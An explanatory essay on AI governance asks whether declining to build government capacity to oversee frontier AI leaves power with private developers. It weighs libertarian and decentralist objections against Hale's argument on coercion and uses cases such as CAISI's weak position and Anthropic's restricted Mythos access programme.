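# Does Withholding Government AI Oversight Leave Power with Private Developers?

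## What is state AI capacity, and what does withholding it mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A single model can write software, find security flaws, draft contracts and work for hours on a task with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and are known in AI policy as frontier developers. Governments buy the models and worry about them, but in most countries no official has the right to examine one before its developer puts it to use.

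The dispute over whether governments should acquire the right to oversee AI, and the staff to use it, is about power as much as safety. Some libertarians hold that the state is the greater danger because it can coerce people, and that it should therefore get few powers over AI. Decentralists hold that no single actor, public or private, should control advanced AI, and that capability should spread widely. Both camps advise against building government capacity to oversee AI, since whoever wins control of the state will also control that capacity. Their critics answer that without it, a few companies end up with power that nobody can check. All of them fear concentration of power, in which a few people can impose decisions on many others who cannot refuse the decisions, correct them or remove the people who make them, but they disagree about who those few people would be.

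### The parts of state AI capacity

State AI capacity is a government's ability to understand and govern advanced AI. It has three parts. Expertise means having people who can test a model and interpret the results. Access to information means being able to examine models before release, along with the developer's records about training, accidents and internal deployment (the company's own use of a model, whether or not it ever releases it). Legal authority is the power to make a developer do something or stop doing it. A government can have any one of these without the other two. An oversight body, meaning a public agency or institute that examines frontier developers or their models, may have all three or only some.

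Expertise lets a government evaluate AI models, but it does not by itself let the government require changes to them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In 2026 it also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the website of NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that it published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. American officials could therefore test it without Z.ai's help, but they could not make Z.ai change anything, whatever they found.

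A government can also have access to models without the expertise or authority to act on it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encouraged developers to give the federal government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before its release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. A department that received a model on those voluntary terms but employed no evaluators would have nobody to study it and no power to postpone its release.

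The best example for authority is less clear-cut. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger CAISI, describes the decision as the outcome of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI, which is part of the same department, had relevant expertise and appears to have tested a model days before it went offline, but the people with authority seem to have made little use of its results.

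Some parts of state AI capacity are easier to withhold than others. Building expertise takes money and years of hiring, and access depends on a statute or a company's goodwill. But much of the legal authority already exists, because legislatures passed laws on exports, fraud, competition and national security long before frontier models existed. A country that declines to create an AI agency therefore goes without most of the expertise and much of the access, but keeps much of the authority.

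Withholding also takes more than one form. A legislature can refuse to set up an oversight body, as a consistent libertarian would want. It can set one up but underfund it, or leave it without a statute, so that a later official can close it with a memo. An executive can keep the body running but ignore it. The United States has done all of these except refuse outright, though hardly anyone on either side of the argument seems to have recommended that combination.

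### The argument in premises

The critics' case against withholding, stripped down, runs like this:

1. Frontier developers will hold great power whatever the state does.
2. Only a capable state can check them.
3. So a society that withholds capacity from its state leaves that power with the developers.

The opening claim is too strong, because a government could nationalise the companies or halt their work, and bills to pause development are before Congress. The argument still works if "whatever the state does" is narrowed to "under any policy that a government is likely to adopt". It also depends on a forecast that AI will be powerful and scarce enough to make its owners this powerful. If good models become cheap and common, developers will have less power. Decentralists hope for that outcome, and they would say that heavy regulation makes it less likely.

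Libertarians and decentralists object most to the word "only" in the claim that only a capable state can check developers. They point to rival companies, courts, customers and open-weight models as checks that need no new agency. The word "capable" deserves as much attention but gets less. The export controls on Mythos and Fable suggest that a state can stop a company while knowing little about what it is stopping. But a state without expertise cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one made by a company it dislikes. The defensible claim is therefore the narrower one that only a capable state can check developers according to what their models actually do.

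The claim that power stays "with the developers" implies both that developers go unchecked and that the state stays out. The argument as listed supports only the first part. The second requires assuming that a state without an oversight body has little power over AI, an assumption that neither side tends to state. Libertarians need it too, since refusing to build an agency protects nobody from the state if the state can exert power over the companies in other ways.

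That assumption is doubtful. Besides the export controls, there is the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on 5 November 2026. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the underlying memorandum. The task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, recommend priorities, coordinate the department's own lawsuits, and write guidance on prosecution and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. Its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and elsewhere. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, so this is not a plan for controlling frontier developers, and its practical effect is unknown. Still, it shows how much enforcement power a government can organise around AI by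 memorandum, while the office that tests the models cannot compel anyone.

If the assumption is false, withholding capacity would instead leave a country with powerful companies and a powerful state that understands them poorly.

### What exists in December 2026

Four bodies matter most for the comparison.

| Body | Staff | Money per year | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Less than a third of UK AISI's | $10m appropriation; about $15m with a loan | None; it tests by agreement |
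| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | More than three times CAISI's | Roughly $80m to $90m | None of its own; it tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 100 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand documents, test models, require restrictions and propose fines |
| Super Intelligence Force (United States) | A committee of office-holders | No separate budget reported | None of its own; its members' agencies have theirs |

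CAISI's appropriation has been $10 million for three fiscal years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute's budget is inferred from two ratios. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer gives the British institute almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which implies almost $90 million.

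Developers plan to spend far more. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, which averages about $14 million an hour. CAISI's annual appropriation would cover about 42 minutes of that spending, and the British institute's budget about six hours. The comparison is crude, since Stargate is only a plan, several firms share its cost, and testing a model costs far less than building one. Salaries are probably the tighter constraint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI needs resources to recruit them even for short "tours of duty".

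Transformer calls CAISI's technical staff some of the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety. But the institution around them is unstable. The White House removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. CyberScoop reported Kevin Stine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, as saying that NIST has lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office last year. Neither CAISI's Frontier Assessment team nor its Partnerships team, which manages the agreements with developers, was hiring, according to the careers page that NIST (2026) updated on 30 September.

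In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Since then the centre has moved closer to the president. In October The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, as relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the move to bring prominence and perhaps money. Either could happen, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which has now that the assessments are no longer public. Oversight was never CAISI's only purpose. NIST's list of CAISI's duties includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary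 regulation" by foreign governments.

The British institute has no regulatory powers either, so its advantage over CAISI is in money and standing. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its expertise gives it influence, but only for as long as developers and ministers choose to listen.

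Only the European Commission's AI Office has all three parts of state capacity to some degree. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, run its own evaluations, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, too recently to judge how the Commission will use them. They apply only to models that developers place on the European market, and the most prominent of those developers have their headquarters and do most of their training elsewhere.

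The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its name follows his 29 September order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). CAISI has changed its name to match and is now officially CAISSI, though the older acronym is more familiar. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Its vice chairs are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries as members.

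The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility, a period that ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would treat industry as the primary vehicle for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Under its charter, the Force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response within existing authorities, and the president can extend its work or transfer its functions to an agency. The Force is close to the reverse of CAISI, because its members lead agencies with strong legal powers but none of those named in the press tests models professionally.

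### Who could change this, and when

Congress has passed no binding law on frontier AI, and the president does not want broad mandatory rules. His June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar*, his administration prefers voluntary safeguards such as internal controls and outside assessments. It relies on a voluntary accord that company heads signed in September.

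In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The law firm expects the new majorities, which take over in January 2027, to press for rules on frontier models, but it also expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

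The vote counts support that caution. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Even ending debate on an ordinary Senate bill takes 60 votes. Some Republicans back frontier AI bills, so a compromise is possible, but a law the president opposes would need many more Republican votes.

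But committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night that the new majority would have to "plant new forests" for the paper. Access to information is therefore the part of state capacity most likely to grow in 2027, at least through documents and testimony. Interpreting that material takes expertise, and the president can veto the funding for it. The two branches may be closer on funding than they appear, since Kratsios told the House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

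## Why do libertarians and decentralists oppose government oversight of AI?

A consistent libertarian would disagree with Kratsios's remark that CAISI could use more resources, though most people would not. *Misalignment by design*, the first part of an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, explains why most plainly. It argues that by and large the federal government should not regulate AI, and that the urgent task is to stop "governance machinery" from taking root, because once a government has a capacity, the political pressure to use it becomes immense.

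Several arguments can lead someone to oppose government oversight of AI, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. Some count only against strong powers such as licensing, which requires a developer to get government approval before it trains or releases a model. Others would count against almost any public body that deals with AI.

### The knowledge argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave this argument its standard form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central economic planning. An economy depends on facts such as which machine is idle, which supplier is late and what a customer would pay. Millions of people each know a few of these facts, which change quickly and are hard to write down, so no central office can gather them in time. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek added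 that competition between rival attempts uncovers facts that nobody would otherwise have learned.

Libertarians and decentralists argue that nobody knows in advance which AI uses, safeguards or business models will work, and that many people trying different things will find out faster than an agency could. They also argue that an official who must approve each model will tend to block too much, because the public will blame him for approving a harmful product but hardly anyone will notice if he blocks a useful one.

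This argument is persuasive about the uses of AI but much less so about dangerous capabilities. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it can break into a power company's control system, and before release the developer is usually the only one in a position to do so. That knowledge is then concentrated in one company rather than scattered among millions of customers, which is the reverse of the situation Hayek described.

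Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, uses dispersed knowledge to make a different point. Replying to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he predicts that the owner of a chip factory will demand firm guarantees that an AI developer won't share the factory's data with competitors, so no single AI system will come to know everything. If he is right, that somewhat weakens one fear about developers. But his forecast concerns business data, and he makes an exception for biology, where he thinks an AI could plausibly design a catastrophic weapon.

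### The ratchet and the successor problem

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during the twentieth century largely through emergencies, above all the two world wars and the Depression. In each, officials took new powers and the public accepted them. Afterward the government gave up only some of those powers, so the next emergency started from a higher level. Higgs thought this ratchet worked partly through opinion, because people get used to the controls they live under. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war against Germany, and President Roosevelt invoked it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country.

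Infonomena's *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both*, a newsletter essay from the first wave of alarm about ChatGPT, applies similar reasoning to AI. Its example is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 to protect networks. Infonomena accuses the agency of stretching "infrastructure" to include what people believe, and then of pressing social media companies to remove true posts about Covid-19 and voting. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the agency had coerced anyone.

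Governments sometimes give powers back. The United States returned the railways to their owners in 1920, after wartime control, and dropped most of its price controls soon after the Second World War. The ratchet is therefore only a tendency. A proposal to oversee AI deserves more suspicion if it is made during a panic and has no end date.

The successor problem arises even without an emergency. Whoever designs an oversight body will not always run it, so even people who trust the present government should consider how one they fear would use the same powers. One of Ball's readers had this worry about the White House's plan for pre-release review of models. The reader hoped for a "light-touch check-in" but feared something that could "harden into full regulatory control under future administrations". Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with an interview podcast, that his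 big concern was that society would lock itself into "some suboptimal dynamic". Friedman (2026), in *Freedom First*, responds to the same worry by placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom in the name of safety. They should have to show that the restriction is necessary, narrow and unlikely to create the concentration of power it is meant to prevent.

### The coercion argument

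A company has to persuade people to deal with it, and customers who dislike its terms can walk away. It cannot tax, conscript or imprison them, whereas people who refuse the state face fines and eventually jail. CEI builds on this difference when it says that AI's ability to monitor and classify people can be liberating in private hands and voluntary transactions, but becomes something else in the hands of government. Governments used to need a great many people to watch millions of others, and AI removes much of that need.

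The argument is right that AI companies have no police or prisons. It is weaker on the freedom to refuse, which protects people only if they have an alternative and are themselves the ones at risk. If a thief uses an AI model to steal a patient's medical records, the patient may never have been the developer's customer, and so never had a contract to turn down. Libertarians reply that theft is already a crime and that victims can already sue for negligence. That is a reasonable answer when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, but a poor one when the harm is too large to compensate.

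### Thierer's case against nationalisation

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay of 8 June by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, is the fullest recent version of the libertarian case. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and journalists had reported that Trump officials were discussing shares in firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and rejects both.

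Thierer's first objection to government co-ownership of AI companies comes from Hayek. The government would have to decide which firms to support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses to accept, and those decisions would replace discovery by competition. Thierer adds that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms.

Thierer also argues that firms that depend on officials will put their effort into pleasing them, and that the officials will come to protect the firms they know, a process called regulatory capture. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is always under pressure to protect the companies it regulates. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that capture had gone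 so deep that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it. This history supports Thierer on capture but counts against the ratchet argument, because the government did abolish an entrenched agency, though it took about four decades.

Thierer also warns that the United States would lose its lead over other countries under state direction, because private investment and openness to new firms created that lead. This is the least convincing part of the essay. The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, and Chinese developers make strong models under a government that directs its economy far more than Washington does.

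Thierer's last objection concerns speech. People will use AI to find and produce information, so an official with influence over a developer can influence what the public reads. He gives two cases. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and the anti-Trump comments of late-night hosts.

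These two cases are the best evidence in the essay. The steel plant case shows that officials can overrule a company's managers without owning it outright. The FCC case clearly illustrates the successor problem. Carr relied on a duty to serve the "public interest" that Congress wrote into broadcasting law in 1927 and kept in 1934, and legislators then could not have known who would be interpreting it ninety years later.

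Thierer's essay opposes only some forms of government oversight, which matters for the wider dispute. He attacks licensing, compliance mandates and "centralized oversight structures", which he says nationalisation would bring. He accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations as more sensible ways to deal with AI, and in testimony at a House hearing he pointed to the discrimination and data security laws that already cover AI systems. He does not discuss an agency that tests models and publishes its findings.

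### How the decentralist case differs

Libertarians and decentralists often oppose licensing together, which can obscure how much they disagree about what should happen instead. A libertarian can accept a very large AI company if it won its customers fairly, while a decentralist objects to any company having that much control, however it gained it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls), is the best-known decentralist writing about AI. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restates a programme he first set out in a November 2023 article on techno-optimism. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants technology to speed up, with priority for technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them attack others. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines,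 more secure operating systems, and cryptographic proofs that let people prove their citizenship without revealing who they are. He also sees a political benefit, since people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful protector. With quick vaccines, for instance, a government has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

Buterin's fear of the state goes further than CEI's. Even a despotic empire used to have limited reach, because the ruler could not watch everyone and had to rely on local agents who might disobey. Soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to carry out atrocities. Buterin thinks AI could remove both limits. When he wrote, OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he inferred that an elite of the same size, "or even a 5-person board", might be able to control a whole country.

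Buterin mentions a board deliberately, because he had just watched OpenAI's directors dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the basis of secret information and refuse to explain themselves until employees threatened to leave. He complains that too many plans for saving the world give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope the group uses it wisely. He counts licensing among those plans because it would confine AI development to fewer people. To support his argument, he ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether respondents would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven of them, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents probably follow Buterin or similar accounts, so the polls are better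 evidence of what decentralists think than of what the public thinks.

Buterin acknowledges the main weakness in his own side's case, calling the balance that some decentralists expect among many competing AI systems an unstable equilibrium. Ethereum's developers had to make a coordinated effort to reduce the share of the network running one program, Prysm, from above 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. Many ordinary markets also drift towards monopoly, and a self-improving AI might pull ahead of its rivals before anyone could react.

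For that reason he accepts more public power than most libertarians would. He describes his position as a pragmatic techno-libertarianism that tolerates some government intervention now to prevent a worse loss of freedom later. By 2025 he favoured legal liability rules as a first step and, if those proved too weak, would consider an international "soft pause" that cut the world's industrial-scale computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, summarised his strategy as empowering individuals rather than governments. But somebody would have to register the hardware and have the power to shut it off, even if, as Buterin suggests, several international bodies had to agree each week to keep it running.

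His preference for defence also depends on defenders having time. Smog and the damage to the ozone layer, two of his examples of problems that people later fixed, built up over decades and left people alive to work on solutions. People can't improve their defences gradually against a harm that is catastrophic the first time.

### The Clipper chip and the Snowden disclosures

Both camps often point to two episodes in recent American history. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a method designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. One of the agencies was NIST, which now houses CAISI. The scheme was voluntary, but the administration hoped that its own purchases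 would make the chip a standard. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Hardly anyone outside government wanted the phones, and by 1996 the plan had failed.

The Clipper chip episode shows that a government can ask a technical standards agency to serve its security agencies, which is a fair warning about CAISI. But the state did not get what it wanted, because buyers could refuse the chip and an outsider obtained the hardware and tested it.

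In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long, and obtaining users' communications from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies through a programme called PRISM. President Bush had started the phone programme on his own authority in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A secret court approved it in 2006, and President Obama continued it. In March 2013, when a senator asked whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said no, "not wittingly". An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and the next month Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection. Congress renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and again in 2024.

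This is the best historical support for both the ratchet and the successor problem. An emergency programme lasted almost fourteen years, passed from a president of one party to a president of the other, and stayed secret until someone broke the law to reveal it. But it is poor evidence that private companies offer a refuge. The government got the data from companies, and Yahoo challenged the demands in a secret court and lost in 2008.

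The NSA's phone records programme, the case libertarians cite most often, is also doubtful evidence against oversight bodies. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and the bodies meant to check it were the weak part of the system. One of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, could only investigate, report and advise. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. That finding strengthened the position of members of Congress who wanted to end the programme, so the board did useful work even without any power to compel.

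### Do the arguments reach a body that only measures?

Libertarians and decentralists write mostly about ownership, licensing and government's own use of AI. The table gives an estimate of how strong each argument is against three arrangements.

| Argument | Nationalisation | Licensing | A body that only tests and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strong | Strong for uses, weaker for dangerous capabilities | Slight, since testing adds knowledge |
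| Ratchet | Strong | Strong | Some, because the body could gain powers later |
| Successor | Strong | Strong | Some, because a later government gets its staff and records |
| Coercion | Strong | Strong | None while developers can refuse; some if it can compel access |
| Decentralist | Strong | Strong | Slight if it publishes, more if it keeps findings secret |

Hayek's work would offer little support to anyone who opposed the third arrangement on principle. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he said that competition could survive rules on poisonous substances and working hours. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he included standards of weights and measures and the gathering of statistics among the things a government may properly provide. NIST began in 1901 as the national bureau for weights and measures.

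The ratchet argument is stronger, because a body that starts by giving advice can end up giving orders. CISA relied mainly on voluntary cooperation when Congress created it, and in 2022 Congress gave it the power to require companies to report cyber incidents. But the government has also weakened or closed such bodies. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to report to it on new technologies, and stopped funding it in 1995. President Trump left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without a quorum in January 2025 by dismissing its three Democratic members. CAISI has lost its freedom to publish. Some firms that hold licences come to defend the agency that issues them, but few people have money at stake in the survival of an office that writes reports. The government therefore seems more likely to neglect or silence such an office than to give it power over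 companies.

CEI's warning seems to apply to all government capacity, but it combines two kinds. CEI fears a government that can monitor, classify and manage millions of citizens. A laboratory that tests whether a model can write malicious software gives officials no new information about citizens. For the warning to cover such testing, CEI would need to show that it leads to monitoring and managing citizens.

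Dangerous knowledge is the best candidate for that connection. People who learn how a model can break into networks also learn how to use it that way. The NSA once found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017, and the following month the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. An evaluation office that reports only to the White House or to intelligence officials could end up in a similar position. The remedy would be to keep testers apart from security agencies, tell companies quickly about flaws, and publish what is safe to publish. Under present plans, CAISI is moving in the opposite direction on most of these.

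### The reply that a weak state is easier to capture

Critics of the libertarian position can use Higgs's theory against it. If governments take their most lasting powers during emergencies, their behavior in an emergency matters most. Officials without expertise will use whatever powers they already have, such as bans, seizures and export controls, and ask the legislature for more. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If a legislature grants limited powers in calm conditions, with clear boundaries and an end date, it might leave less room for broad ones later.

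The other part of the reply is that a weak oversight body can be controlled by the people it is meant to check. A government that cannot test models has to believe what developers tell it, and a president or an industry can easily push aside an office as small as CAISI. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more generally that liberty needs a strong state and a society strong enough to restrain it. Where the state is too weak, they say, other powerful people dominate.

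Libertarians have a good answer to the point about capture: a company gains little by capturing a weak agency. If the agency has no licences to grant, controlling it gives the company no protection from competitors. But this answer works only if the rest of the government is also weak. In the United States, a company or faction with influence over the president can benefit from export controls and federal contracts whether or not an AI agency exists. Without such an agency, fewer officials are able to say when the technical reasons given for these decisions are false.

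The claim about emergencies is harder to judge, because no country has yet been through an AI disaster with a capable oversight body in place. Nobody knows whether such a body would restrain its government. The response to the September 11 attacks gives some reason for doubt, since the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies had plenty of experts and themselves asked for the new powers.

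## What power do developers hold when no public body can check them?

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale thought it was a mistake to assume, as arguments against state capacity tend to, that a government that declines to regulate has stepped back and left people to deal with one another. He explained why in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the state to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and mostly leave industry alone.

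### Hale's argument and the libertarian reply

Hale argued that when a government protects property, it stops people from attacking the owner and also forces everyone else to leave the property alone, including people who would have taken it peacefully. The owner can lift that prohibition for anyone he likes, so he can ask for something in return. Someone who wants a bag of peanuts pays five cents. A person without money, however, may not eat any food, because somebody owns it, and may not grow food or run machinery, because somebody owns the fields and machines too. He has to work on some owner's terms or go hungry, so Hale concluded that property law coerces him into the work.

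Hale used "coercion" as a neutral term and also applied it to workers who threaten to leave and customers who withhold their money. He argued that a government cannot avoid deciding who holds this kind of power. If it declines to regulate, it keeps in place a distribution of power that its own laws created and its own police enforce.

The state protects a frontier developer's control over its model through trade secret law, contract law and computer crime statutes. The developer could refuse a hospital engineer access without giving a reason, and she would risk prosecution if she logged in anyway, even to test the hospital's own defences.

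Libertarians have a serious answer. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, who called Hale "an intellectual thorn in the side" of people like himself in *The Assault that Failed* (1999), reserves the word "coercion" for threats of force. In Cato Unbound's *Justifying (Some) Coercion* (2007), he excludes refusals to deal, since otherwise almost everything in a market would count. Hayek offered a different test in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* (reprinted 1981), writing that coercion leaves a person worse off than if the coercer had done nothing. By that test, someone who offers a new service at a steep price coerces nobody, because he has added an option.

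Hayek also distinguished enforcing property from directing its use. The state can enforce property through general rules that people know beforehand and that apply equally to everyone. An official who decides case by case which company may release which model makes people depend on his opinion, which Hayek considered one of the most harmful forms of coercion. On this view, the police protect Anthropic's servers under the same rules that protect a bakery's ovens, and the state has not selected Anthropic for any role.

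Hayek's distinction is a good reply to anyone who claims that property and regulation are the same thing, and Hale conceded part of it. He accepted that a person could consistently believe that officials would direct industry worse than markets do. He also wrote that moving control of a factory from its owner to officials would only change who holds the power to constrain others. But the reply does not refute his narrower point that somebody makes the decision either way. Hayek's distinction also rules out less than it seems to. A statute requiring every large developer to report accidents within a fixed time would arguably be as general, and as well known beforehand, as the law of theft.

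Hayek allowed one exception that matters for AI. If one person controls all the water in an oasis and makes unusual demands of those who need it, he is coercing them, although he is only using his property. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski generalises this concern in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026). He thinks libertarians persuade nobody new by defining market exchange as voluntary. He also finds Hale's usage too broad to be useful, because it implies that a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Zwolinski would admit that markets coerce and then ask how much it matters, which depends on whether people have alternatives, whether their vital interests are at stake and whether power is dispersed. By those criteria, some decisions that frontier developers now make alone are much more worrying than others.

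### Who gets a dangerous capability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public and created an access programme instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

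On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code that an attacker could exploit with catastrophic results. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The initial partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws.

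These criteria are sensible, and a public agency might have chosen the same ones. But Anthropic both wrote and applied them, and an organisation it turned down had no public body to appeal to. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They would have qualified under almost any rule because so many people depend on their products. There is no sign that their money bought them a place, but an outsider would have trouble finding out if it had.

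Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. About 200 had access to Mythos Preview in June, or at most roughly one in a thousand. The others were better off than the travellers at Hayek's oasis, because they benefit when Microsoft or Cisco repairs software that they use, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Anthropic's power to choose who had access therefore came from a head start rather than a monopoly. A head start matters a lot in computer security, and Anthropic also restricted the later Mythos 5 and 5.1 to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

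People outside the programme also carried some of its risk. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a Just Security essay from the month of the launch, mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. Its claim that no government could have stopped a wide release now looks too strong, given the export controls that the Commerce Department later imposed. Its claim that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold Mythos back holds up better, since even the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers to reduce systemic risks, does not specify how far they must reduce them.

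### Whether a safety promise survives

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

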